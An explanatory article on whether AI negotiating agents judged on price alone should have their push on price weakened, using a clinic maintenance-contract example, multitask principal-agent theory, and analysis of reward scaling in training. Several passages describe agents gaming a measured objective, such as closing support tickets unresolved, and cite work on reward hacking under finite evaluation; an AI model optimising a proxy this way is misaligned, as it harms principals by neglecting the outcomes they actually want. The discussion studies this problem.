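# Should AI negotiators push less hard on price when other deal terms go unmeasured?

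## What goes wrong when an AI negotiator is judged on price alone?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains for a person or firm and can commit them to a deal. Most current ones are large language models (LLMs) working from written instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum across thousands of suppliers for "tail-spend" contracts, the small purchases that a procurement department seldom has time to negotiate individually. Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators on supplier deals, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026), and the terms their agents agree to are binding.

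Such an agent is easy to grade on price because the figure is in the contract on the day both sides sign, and a program can compare it with a budget or last year's bill. Nobody can grade the supplier's care that way, because its effects show up months later, if at all, and a buyer may never trace a breakdown to the inspection that a technician skipped. Under the multitask model of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employer should attach weak rewards to the tasks it can measure when human employees are in a similar position. The equivalent for software is much less settled.

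### The parties and the terms

The principal is the person or firm the AI agent bargains for. The agent is the delegate, and the other side, human or software, is the counterparty. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) writes that a principal hands over authority to bind, private information and a stake in the outcome. The mandate consists of the instructions, limits and objective that come with that authority. In Liu's tests of LLM negotiators, a mandate sets an amount the delegate may accept at once, a worse amount it must never go beyond, and a band between them where it has to ask first. Some mandates also list documents the delegate may not share without consent.

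In a hypothetical example, a delegate is buying an equipment maintenance contract for a clinic. The clinic would pay at most $100, and the supplier would accept no less than $40. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The bargaining range between them is $60 wide, and any price inside it leaves both sides better off than walking away, at least on the figures they bargain over. The clinic's measured surplus is its reservation price minus the price it pays, so at a price of $70 its surplus is $30.

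Each side normally keeps its reservation price to itself, and Liu's tests suggest why. A careful rule-based delegate captured 70% of the available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence in which the delegate stated its reservation price, it captured nothing, because the scripted counterparty offered exactly that price and held there.

Price is the measured term in the clinic's deal, the part that enters the delegate's score or instructions. An unmeasured term is one that the principal values but does not score, sometimes because they failed to mention it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. To test how well people put their preferences into words, they had 267 people choose between lotteries, with the odds and payoffs on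 the screen, and then write instructions for an agent. Even in this simple setting, the model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted only 71% of a person's later choices from the instructions. It did equally well with no instructions and just two of the person's earlier choices.

The clinic has a harder problem than the traveller. It could write "the supplier must take good care of the machines" into the mandate, and the delegate could get the supplier to agree, but neither could check at the time of the deal whether the supplier would follow through.

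### How a price objective reaches the delegate

The most direct way to make an AI negotiator pursue price alone is to write that goal into its instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents haggle over real cars, electronics and property. The buyer's goal began, "Obtain the lowest possible price within budget". Besides price and budget, it mentioned only the use of effective tactics.

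Real principals give messier instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long marketplace for the company's own staff, Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they would sell, buy and pay, and their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human sign-off. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, presumably because nobody had thought to rule that out.

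Some of those employees asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice, but buyers with aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less. The evidence is thin because the goods were mostly cheap (the median price was $12), but it suggests that an instruction about bargaining style can have little effect. Other parts of a prompt can have a large effect. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience, meaning how little it loses by waiting another round, and told both sides the numbers. Those numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment produced in how buyer and seller split the gains.

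A spending cap is a cruder mandate. It rules out prices above a limit but doesn't set a target below it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments made by software agents, has a "Human Not Present" mode in which the user approves a set of constraints and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a maximum amount and an optional minimum, a total budget for repeat purchases, a list of permitted payees and a window of dates. A separate mandate covers what is in the basket. Developers can add other constraints, but each one needs an evaluation algorithm, and the clinic has no algorithm that can evaluate care at the moment of payment.

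Caps can also change how hard a delegate bargains. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, even though they were told to get the lowest price. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, and was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Some of that difference is probably arithmetic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But the buyers also seem to treat the budget partly as a target, though the principal meant it as a limit.

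The most forceful route is a training reward, a score that the developer uses to adjust the model itself, so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely next time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model as a buyer on 802 consumer products. Where a profitable deal was possible, the reward for closing one was

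(buyer's budget − price paid) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost),

which is the buyer's share of the bargaining range. No deal scored zero, and an offer above the budget scored −1. With the clinic's numbers, treating its reservation price as the budget and the supplier's as the cost, the reward would be 0.5 at a price of $70, about 0.83 at $50, and 1 at $40.

During training, the model first learned to open with very low offers, but it went too far, sellers walked away, and its share of completed deals fell for a while. Since a failed negotiation scored zero, the model learned to open less aggressively, and later to open low again while persuading the seller to stay. By the end it closed 92% of possible deals, and its rate of offers above budget had dropped from about 10% to 0.1%. Failed deals and over-budget offers both lowered the score, and training largely removed them. But a score like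 this would not drop if a seller recovered the lost margin by doing a worse job afterwards, so training would have nothing to correct. That could not happen in this experiment, because the product was fixed and only the price was negotiable.

This can happen even when the delegate has no bad motives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to a "specification gap": the principal cannot write down the whole objective, and the agent optimises the part that is written. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly will close them unresolved. The counterparty may well be the same kind of agent. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the seller trains on price alone, and its reward is its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price.

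### What the lowest price costs the clinic

In the example, the supplier's care also depends on the price. At $70 or more, the supplier does the job properly. Below $70, it starts to save money in ways nobody measures, such as sending junior technicians or putting off preventive visits. Each dollar below $70 costs the clinic $1.50 in breakdowns and cancelled appointments. The clinic's true surplus is its measured surplus minus that loss.

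| Price | Measured surplus | Loss from reduced care | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| $50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| $70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| $80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $85 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Suppose a hard-bargaining delegate gets the price down to $50, the lowest this supplier will concede in practice. Judged on price, it beats a delegate that stops at $70 by $20 and one that settles at $85 by $35. But on true surplus, the delegate that stops at $70 comes first with 30, followed by the hard bargainer with 20 and the one that settles at $85 with 15. If the hard bargainer could push the price down to the supplier's limit of $40, the clinic would be no better off than at $85.

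*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) supports part of this example. It models a private contractor whose contract cannot specify quality, and concludes that the contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically too strong because the contractor ignores the harm to whatever the contract leaves out. But the paper is about when a government should provide a service itself, not what happens as the price falls. The example also relies on the assumption that a supplier with a thin margin cuts more than one with a comfortable margin, and the sharp threshold at $70 is there for convenience.

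Buyers do worry about a similar problem. Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned About Quality* describes an auction with a floor price, for buyers who want a low bid but fear that a bidder who goes too low, in economist Nicola Persico's words, "may be a fly-by-night operator". The low price there attracts a bad supplier, whereas in the clinic's case it makes an adequate supplier worse, but either would harm the clinic.

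Each dollar above $70 hurts the clinic twice as much as each dollar below it. Below $70, a further dollar off the price saves the clinic $1 but costs it $1.50, a net loss of 50 cents. Above $70, each extra dollar is a dollar lost. A delegate that pays $10 too much therefore does as much damage as one that pushes the price $20 too low, which is why $80 and $50 have equal results in the table. A remedy that tells the delegate to go easy on the supplier can quickly cost the clinic more than careless maintenance did.

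The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how actual models might do, if they would win the same share of the range for the clinic as they did on consumer goods. On completed deals, the untrained model kept 24% of the range, which would mean a price of about $86 and a true surplus of about 14. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the models without special training, kept 44%, which would mean a price of about $74 and a true surplus of 26. The trained buyer kept 84%, which would mean a price of about $50 and a true surplus of 20. The trained buyer would therefore get the best price but leave the clinic with less surplus than GPT-5.4 would. GPT-5.4's better result would be luck, since nothing in its instructions concerned the seller's later conduct. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer kept only 41% of the range, or about $76 here, a price at which the supplier still takes full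 care, so a push on price that does harm against a weak counterparty can be harmless against a strong one.

The clinic's records will not help it much to notice and correct the problem, because they contain the price and so make the $50 contract look best. A firm that uses such records to choose between negotiating agents, or to train one, will move towards the harder bargainer each time. People's impressions may not reveal the problem either. In Anthropic's marketplace, some people had a weaker model bargaining for them and got measurably worse prices, yet they rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale). If people miss a loss on price, which they can see, they are unlikely to notice one on maintenance that has not happened yet.

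The errors won't cancel out over many contracts either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats imperfectly specified preferences as a gap between what people want and what their AI chooses. Some of the resulting distortions disappear in large markets if the mistakes are independent and average zero. But mistakes from a price-only mandate are biased in one direction, because every AI negotiator given that mandate pushes towards a cheaper and more careless contract wherever the counterparty concedes.

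The clinic doesn't know that care starts to suffer at $70. If it did, it could solve the problem by giving the delegate $70 as a target price, a price to treat as good enough. Instead, it has its own reservation price, a guess at the supplier's, and a suspicion that somewhere between the two a lower price stops being a better deal. Muting is any change to the mandate or the training that weakens the delegate's push for a better price. It is hard to mute the delegate enough to keep it away from $50 but not so much that it settles for $85.

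## Why does the multitask model prescribe weak incentives?

Like the clinic, employers can often measure only part of the work they care about. A school can score its pupils' tests but not their curiosity, and a factory can count a worker's output more easily than it can judge its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer can measure part of their work well and they would respond strongly to a bonus. In earlier models, performance pay made people work harder but exposed them to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that it directs people's attention, so a strong reward for one task can draw effort away from another.

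### An employee with two tasks

Suppose the clinic employs a human purchasing manager instead of an AI delegate. Part of her job is haggling, which lowers the price, and the clinic can measure the result. The rest is vetting the supplier, which includes checking references, visiting its workshop and agreeing a schedule its technicians can keep. Vetting makes good care more likely, but the clinic has no measure of it. Her effort on haggling is t1 and her effort on vetting is t2.

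The clinic pays her a linear wage, which is a fixed sum plus a rate, *a*, for each unit of measured performance. If she earns 30 cents for every dollar she saves, *a* is 0.3. A low-powered incentive is a small *a*, and under a fixed wage *a* is zero. A linear wage is hard to game. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the example of a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached the target, or can no longer reach it, she may hold back sales for the next month. Under a linear wage, an extra sale always earns her the same amount.

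Measured performance is the manager's effort on haggling plus noise. The clinic can read the price without error, so the noise here is luck. For example, a supplier with idle technicians will give way even to a poor negotiator. Let s² be the variance of the noise and r the manager's risk aversion, which is how much she dislikes an income that depends on luck. In the model, the risk costs her the equivalent of ½·r·a²·s² in money, so doubling the rate a makes the risk four times as costly. The clinic has to cover this cost in her pay, because otherwise she would take a job elsewhere.

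Effort also has a personal cost, C(t1, t2). C11 is how quickly the cost of an additional hour of haggling rises as she haggles more, and C22 is the same for vetting. C12 is how much an hour on one task raises the cost of an additional hour on the other. The model's best-known result comes from assuming that C12 is positive, which means that haggling and vetting compete for her time and energy.

### From her choice to the best rate

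The manager takes the rate, a, as given and haggles until another unit of effort would cost her a. Nobody pays her for vetting, so she stops when another unit would cost her anything. If the clinic raises the rate, she haggles more, which makes vetting more tiring, so she vets less. For each unit of effort she adds to haggling, she cuts vetting by C12/C22 units.

The clinic gains B1 from another unit of haggling and B2 from another unit of vetting. Each extra unit of haggling displaces C12/C22 units of vetting, so its net value to the clinic is only B1 − B2·C12/C22.

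The best rate is the one that maximises the combined gain of the clinic and the manager, since the fixed part of the wage can divide that gain between them in any way they like. Raising the rate is worthwhile as long as the net value of another unit of haggling exceeds its cost to the manager, which is a, by more than the added cost of risk. To get another unit of haggling, the clinic must raise the rate by C11 − C12²/C22, and this adds a·r·s² times that amount to the cost of risk. Setting the two sides equal gives

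B1 − B2·C12/C22 − a = a·r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22),

and solving for a gives

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)).

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same formula from a version with any number of tasks by letting the noise in the measure of one task become infinite. The numerator is the net value of haggling, and the denominator lowers the rate further if the manager dislikes risk and luck plays a large part.

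Some invented numbers show how much each part matters. Let C11 and C22 be 1, C12 be 0.5 and B1 be 1.

| Value of vetting (B2) | Best rate if risk matters (r·s² = 1) | Best rate if she is indifferent to risk (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −0.50 |

The top row is close to the older theory, in which only the measured task matters. A manager who is indifferent to risk should keep every dollar she saves, and a risk-averse one should keep 57 cents of each dollar. When vetting is worth as much to the clinic as haggling, both rates halve. Incentives should therefore be weaker even without risk aversion, which lowers the rate further. When vetting is worth twice as much as haggling, the best rate is zero, although haggling is still useful and the clinic can still measure its result. In the bottom row, the clinic would ideally charge the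 manager for saving money. She could avoid the charge by agreeing to a higher price, so in practice the clinic would set the rate at zero.

Suppose vetting and haggling are equally valuable, risk matters, and on a fixed wage the manager would put one unit of effort into each task. If the clinic ignores vetting and sets the rate at 0.57, she raises haggling to 1.76 units and cuts vetting to 0.62. The clinic's benefit rises by 0.38, but it must compensate her 0.22 for the added effort and 0.16 for the risk, which leaves it no better off than with a fixed wage. At the correct rate of 0.29, it would have gained about 0.10 over the fixed wage.

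A small cut from the full rate helps because the clinic loses very little at first. When the manager keeps every dollar she saves, her last bit of haggling saves the clinic only about as much as her effort is worth. The vetting she does with the freed time is still worth a good deal more than the effort it takes.

If haggling and vetting didn't compete, C12 would be zero, B2 would drop out of the formula, and the clinic could reward savings as if vetting didn't exist. The two tasks might even help each other. For example, a workshop visit might show the manager both what the service costs the supplier and how carefully its technicians work. The best rate would then go up, to 0.86 if C12 is −0.5 and B2 is 1.

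### The vetting that nobody pays for

Lowering the rate helps only if the manager does some vetting without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy their work up to a limit and need a reward only to go beyond it. Loyalty to the clinic or boredom could also motivate unpaid vetting. Whatever the motive, a strong reward for haggling crowds out this vetting.

If she would do no vetting without being paid for it, lowering her rate only reduces haggling, because she does no vetting either at 57 cents in the dollar or on a fixed wage. The best rate is then B1/(1 + r·s²·C11), which is 0.5 with the same numbers, however much the clinic values vetting. If she also dislikes haggling from the first minute, she does neither task on a fixed wage.

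The paper's strongest result also depends on this unpaid effort. The paper treats attention as a single pool, so an hour of work feels the same to the employee whichever task she spends it on. Any reward for haggling, however small, then leads her to spend all her time haggling. If a contract without any vetting would be worthless to the clinic, the best reward rate for haggling is therefore zero, even if she is indifferent to risk. On a fixed wage, she works until work stops being pleasant, and since she doesn't mind how she divides her time, she is willing to divide it as the clinic asks.

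Holmstrom and Milgrom use the multitask model to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where, they argue, buyers can specify and check quality. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline.

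How strong incentives should be also depends on who bears the loss when someone neglects the unmeasured task. According to the studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, managers of restaurants owned by a fast-food chain typically received no incentive pay on sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, so a strong reward for this month's sales is less dangerous. Similarly, a purchasing manager who had to pay for breakdowns herself could safely keep much more of each dollar she saved.

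### When the lower price does the damage

The clinic's loss in the maintenance deal came from the low price itself, not from neglected vetting. This case is closer to the economist George Baker's models of distorted performance measures, in which an employee can raise the measured number in ways that don't help the employer, or that do harm.

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives a simple version. Suppose the manager can lower the price by trimming or by squeezing. Trimming removes waste, such as two visits where one would do, and each dollar trimmed is worth a dollar to the clinic. Squeezing cuts into the supplier's margin. As in the deal below $70, each dollar squeezed saves $1 and causes $1.50 of harm, so its true value is −$0.50. The price record doesn't show which one lowered the price. The manager is indifferent to risk, and her effort on each activity is half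 the square of the amount she does, so at a reward of b per dollar she does b of each.

Write f1 and f2 for the true value of a unit of trimming and of squeezing, and g1 and g2 for what each adds to measured savings. The best reward is

b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2) / (g1² + g2²).

For the clinic, the best reward is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 1), or 25 cents for each dollar saved. At a reward of 50 cents, the harm from squeezing and the cost of effort cancel the whole benefit of trimming. If the manager keeps the full dollar, she and the clinic together are worse off than if she hadn't tried to save anything. If squeezing did $2 of harm per dollar saved, the best reward would be zero.

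Gibbons points out that the tasks in this version don't compete for attention, and the manager does nothing without pay. So weak rewards can be right even for an employee who does no unpaid work, provided that some of the actions that raise the score do harm. The manager still finds effort burdensome, so a smaller reward leads to less squeezing.

The formula also separates faults of scale from faults of alignment in a measure. If the measure exaggerates what each unit of effort is worth, its scale is wrong and the reward per point should be smaller. Alignment depends on the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. The best reward is the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of that angle. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, so that the measure rewards the right mix of activities, and zero when they are at right angles, so that rewarding the measure achieves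 nothing. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use the same angle to measure distortion and add the cost of risk, which lowers the reward further.

A measure can rise and fall with the real goal in past records and still be badly aligned with it. Gibbons notes that a company's yearly earnings and share price may move together with the business cycle, even though a bonus on earnings would lead managers to neglect the long run. Similarly, the clinic could find that its cheaper contracts also went more smoothly and wrongly conclude that price is a well-aligned measure. It may have bought those contracts in years when good technicians were easy to hire, in which case the pattern doesn't show what happens when a manager pushes the price down.

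Removing a bonus may not remove the incentive. Kaarbøe and Olsen observe that teachers can have a reason to teach to the test without a bonus, because good scores may bring them a higher salary later. Choosing negotiators by their price records likewise gives them a reason to push on price.

Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo to show what strong rewards on a distorted measure can do. The bank pushed branch managers hard to sell more products to existing customers and checked their results daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. Opening these accounts served only to raise the sales count, unlike haggling, which is useful work even though it takes attention from vetting.

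### Tests on human workers

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the central prediction on 126 workers at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers packed products or did simple assembly. Managers counted each person's output but inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace each defect to a worker.

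For about a day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than normal output. The bonus was generous, at roughly 40% of base pay. For another day, the same worker received only a letter encouraging hard work. Half the workers had the bonus first.

Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The second figure exaggerates the damage because it comes from a regression on logarithms, which gives great weight to a change from almost no defects to a few. The average defect rate rose from 1.2% of possible defects to 1.6%. That is still the direction the model predicts. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the normal level, with no significant rise in defects in the same regression. The workers could evidently speed up somewhat without becoming careless, but they became more careless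 when they were paid for speed.

The defect rate before the experiment also gives some support to the assumption about unpaid effort. It was only 0.9%, although a worker had almost no chance of being blamed for a defect.

The experiment doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake. Output rose even after subtracting the defective work, so whether the bonus was worthwhile depends on what a defect costs, which enters the formula through B2. Going by the plain averages, and assuming at most one defect per unit, 100 units with 1.2 defects became about 116 units with 1.9. A defect would have to cost around 25 times what a good unit earns to cancel that gain, before counting the bonus itself. A defect in a safety device could plausibly cost that much, though one in a wall clock is unlikely to.

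The effect also varied with workers' existing pay scheme. Workers on a flat hourly wage produced 29.0% more under the bonus, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Those already on piece rates, who earned a fixed amount per unit, produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so the bonus could change little. They call this speculative, and the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks. If they are right, the damage to quality depends on how hard people are already working as well as on the size of the new reward.

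Earlier studies found weak or mixed evidence of such a trade-off. Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in most of those studies knew that their employer could see the quality of their work. They cite a study in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic referees for meeting a deadline. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

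The model fits less well with a trial in India that tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's own leading example, the teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. Teachers received about $14 a year for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' maths and language scores, according to Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India*. If teaching those subjects competed with everything else, science and social studies should have suffered. Instead, pupils did better in all four subjects than pupils in comparison schools. After two years the gains in maths and language were 0.28 and 0.16 standard deviations, according to the research centre J-PAL, and pupils improved on questions that tested understanding as well as memory.

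The formula fits this result if C12 is negative, for example because a teacher who comes to school prepared for maths finds science easier to teach. It also fits if better reading helps pupils in every subject, which would make B1 larger. In either case the reward should be stronger. But science and social studies are a weak test of the theory, because they resemble the rewarded subjects and are easy to examine. A decline in curiosity might not have shown up on any test in the trial.

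Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found another way the prediction can fail. In their laboratory and field experiments, piece rates could produce more and better work than a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how well the employer can monitor them and take a piece rate as a sign that it can monitor them well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees know exactly what the employer can measure, so a reward can't change their beliefs about monitoring. The purchasing manager might vet suppliers more carefully under a savings bonus, but only while she believed the bonus meant that the clinic was also watching the rest of her work.

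## Does the argument hold for an agent that has no cost of effort?

A purchasing manager whose bonus is halved haggles less, because the smaller bonus no longer makes up for the last tiring hour. The clinic's AI delegate doesn't get tired and has no salary, so it doesn't seem to need motivating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a human employee has interests of her own, whereas an AI has only the goal its designer gives it.

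They still think the multitask lesson carries over. Designers leave things out of a reward for much the same reasons that people leave them out of a contract: they don't think of every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and they can't verify some things they care about. Once the reward omits something, the AI's goal differs from the human's. Their example is a self-driving car, whose designers can easily reward speed but not consideration for other drivers. They suggest rewarding speed less strongly than the designers could, so that the less reliable reward for cooperative driving has its full effect.

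In that example, the car gets at least some reward for cooperation, so a weaker reward for speed shifts the balance towards cooperation. The clinic's delegate gets no reward for the supplier's care, which makes a large difference.

### Why half the reward changes nothing

Suppose each option's score is its measured surplus, and the delegate always picks the option with the highest score. The supplier would accept either $70 or $50, which score 30 and 50. If the clinic halves the reward, they score 15 and 25, and the delegate still picks $50, as it would for a hundredth of the reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states the general rule that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An action's value is the sum of the rewards expected to follow it, so scaling every reward scales every action's value by the same factor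 and preserves their ranking.

The manager responds to a smaller bonus only because she weighs it against her own cost of effort. In the version by Gibbons, where she can trim waste or squeeze the supplier, she does *b* dollars of each when the reward is *b* per dollar. If her cost of effort were a tenth as high, she would do 10*b* dollars of each. As that cost approaches zero, any positive reward leads her to squeeze the supplier as far as possible. A delegate with no cost of effort would therefore respond to whether the clinic rewards a lower price, but not to the size of the reward.

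Risk aversion, the other reason for a low rate in the 1991 formula, disappears as well, because the delegate has no income. But a designer can create a similar effect by changing how the score rises with surplus. Suppose the delegate can buy at $70 for certain (a surplus of $30) or hold out for $50 (a surplus of $50) and risk losing the deal, which would score zero. If it maximises its expected surplus, it holds out whenever the chance of success is above 60%, and halving the reward doesn't change that threshold. If the score is the square root of the surplus, the threshold rises to 77%. If the score stops rising at a surplus of $30, the delegate never holds out. The square root only discourages risk, so if $50 were also certain, a delegate scored that way would still choose it.

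### Smaller rewards in training

The rule about optimal policies doesn't cover every way a reward can affect a model during training. Liu and colleagues trained their price-only buyer with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same negotiation several times, eight in their case, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards.

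That division cancels the size of the reward. With the clinic's numbers, a group of two attempts that close at $70 and $50 earns rewards of 0.5 and 0.83, which GRPO turns into −1 and +1. If the clinic halves both rewards, the results are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference. A saving of $1 therefore pushes the model as hard as a saving of $20. Without the division, scaling down the rewards would make the training steps smaller but leave the optimum unchanged.

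The division can also cancel out a small weight on price relative to other goals. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes groups in which every attempt fails at the main task. GRPO then scales a minor bonus up to full size, however small its coefficient, because little else distinguishes the attempts. The clinic could have the same problem if it gave a large reward for a signed inspection schedule and a tiny one for price. Whenever all the attempts got the schedule signed, the training would depend on price alone.

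A smaller reward does mute the delegate if training also penalises it for departing from its earlier behaviour. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

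where β is the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio of the penalty to the scale of the reward matters, according to *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Suppose that before training the delegate closes at $70 nine times in ten and at $50 once in ten. If β is 0.1, training raises the share of $50 deals to 76%. With half the reward, it raises the share only to 37%. The delegate now has something to weigh price against, namely its old habits. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so nothing in their objective held the buyer back in this way.

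Telling the delegate about a smaller reward is unlikely to change its behavior much. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested two models on 60 tasks in 240 trials and found that the wording of incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated computing resources to the agents raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. The tasks were not negotiations, and 240 trials may be too few to detect a small effect. But the result fits Su's argument that mentioning a bonus doesn't change what the agent can do or what it gets for doing it.

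Models aren't pure maximizers before price training. Liu and colleagues told an untrained model to spend as little as possible on a bottle of cologne, with a budget of $56. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and closed at $30. The rule about scaling therefore describes a model trained on price better than one working from a prompt.

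### Where the tasks still compete

The argument for weak incentives can still apply to the firm behind the delegate, even where it fails for the delegate itself, because the firm bears the cost of effort. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (units of text) to spend on a job. If the clinic hires a vendor to negotiate for a share of the savings, the vendor makes and pays for these choices. Much like the purchasing manager, it has less reason to pay for hard bargaining when its share is smaller. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the agent switches technology when its share crosses a threshold, so a small cut could cause a sudden drop in capability. The vendor may also have other interests. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of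 Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims the software may serve alongside the user's.

A principal can also write a cost into the delegate's instructions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested models in a text game where an agent can earn a reward for itself or pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol paid in 99% of cases when the fee was 0.15 and in 4% when it was 0.40. If the clinic charged its delegate a notional $2 for each extra round of haggling, a similar model might stop earlier, and the size of the reward for a low price would matter again.

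Haggling might leave the manager too tired to vet the supplier. The delegate doesn't tire, but its computation is limited. Liu and colleagues allowed the buyer six messages of at most 300 tokens each during training, and under limits like these, arguing about price leaves a delegate less room to ask about technicians. This trade-off is fairly weak, because the clinic can usually buy more computation for much less than another hour of a manager's time would cost.

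The trade-off between price and maintenance within the deal is harder to remove. Below $70, the supplier makes up for the lower price by providing worse maintenance. More computation doesn't prevent this, and it may do harm if it makes the delegate better at getting the price down.

### What remains when the push on price weakens

Weaker pay helped with the purchasing manager because she did some vetting without being paid for it. An AI delegate needs a counterpart to that unpaid effort, a residual concern for what its principal wants. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build one into a multitask model of AI agents. Their model rests on five axioms:

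- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- When an agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because tools can work badly together even if each works well alone.

The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, and effort on each has diminishing returns. It behaves as if it put a weight L on the evaluation signal and 1 − L on the principal's real aims. If a dimension is worth w to the principal and has weight r in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of L·r + (1 − L)·w. When the evaluation doesn't cover the dimension, r is zero and the agent's weight falls to (1 − L)·w.

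The main result needs only the first four axioms. When every dimension gets some effort, the unmeasured ones get less than the principal would want, and the principal is worse off than under the ideal division. This happens because the agent's weight on a dimension, divided by its true value w, is 1 − L if the dimension is unmeasured and always higher if it is measured, since the evaluation adds L·r/w. With a fixed budget, effort therefore moves from the unmeasured dimensions to the measured ones, even if the evaluation weights every measured dimension correctly.

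For example, suppose there is one measured and one unmeasured dimension, each worth 1, and results grow with the square root of effort. The agent equalises the marginal gains from effort on each dimension, so it divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. With a reward weight of 1, the unmeasured dimension's share of effort is (1 − L)² / (1 + (1 − L)²). The table also shows what happens if the principal reduces the reward weight.

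| Weight on the evaluation (L) | Unmeasured share of effort, r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With r at 1, the principal loses about 5% of the best possible value when L is 0.5, and 23% when L is 0.9. Muting works well in the second row and requires a drastic cut in the third. It has no effect in the last row, because the agent cares only about the evaluation, so the size of the reward cancels out.

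The agent in this model uses its whole budget whatever the reward, so lowering the reward never reduces its effort. The best reward weight is zero as long as L is below 1. Wang and Huang don't draw this conclusion, since they assume that every measured dimension has a positive reward. This result resembles the case in which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a fixed wage.

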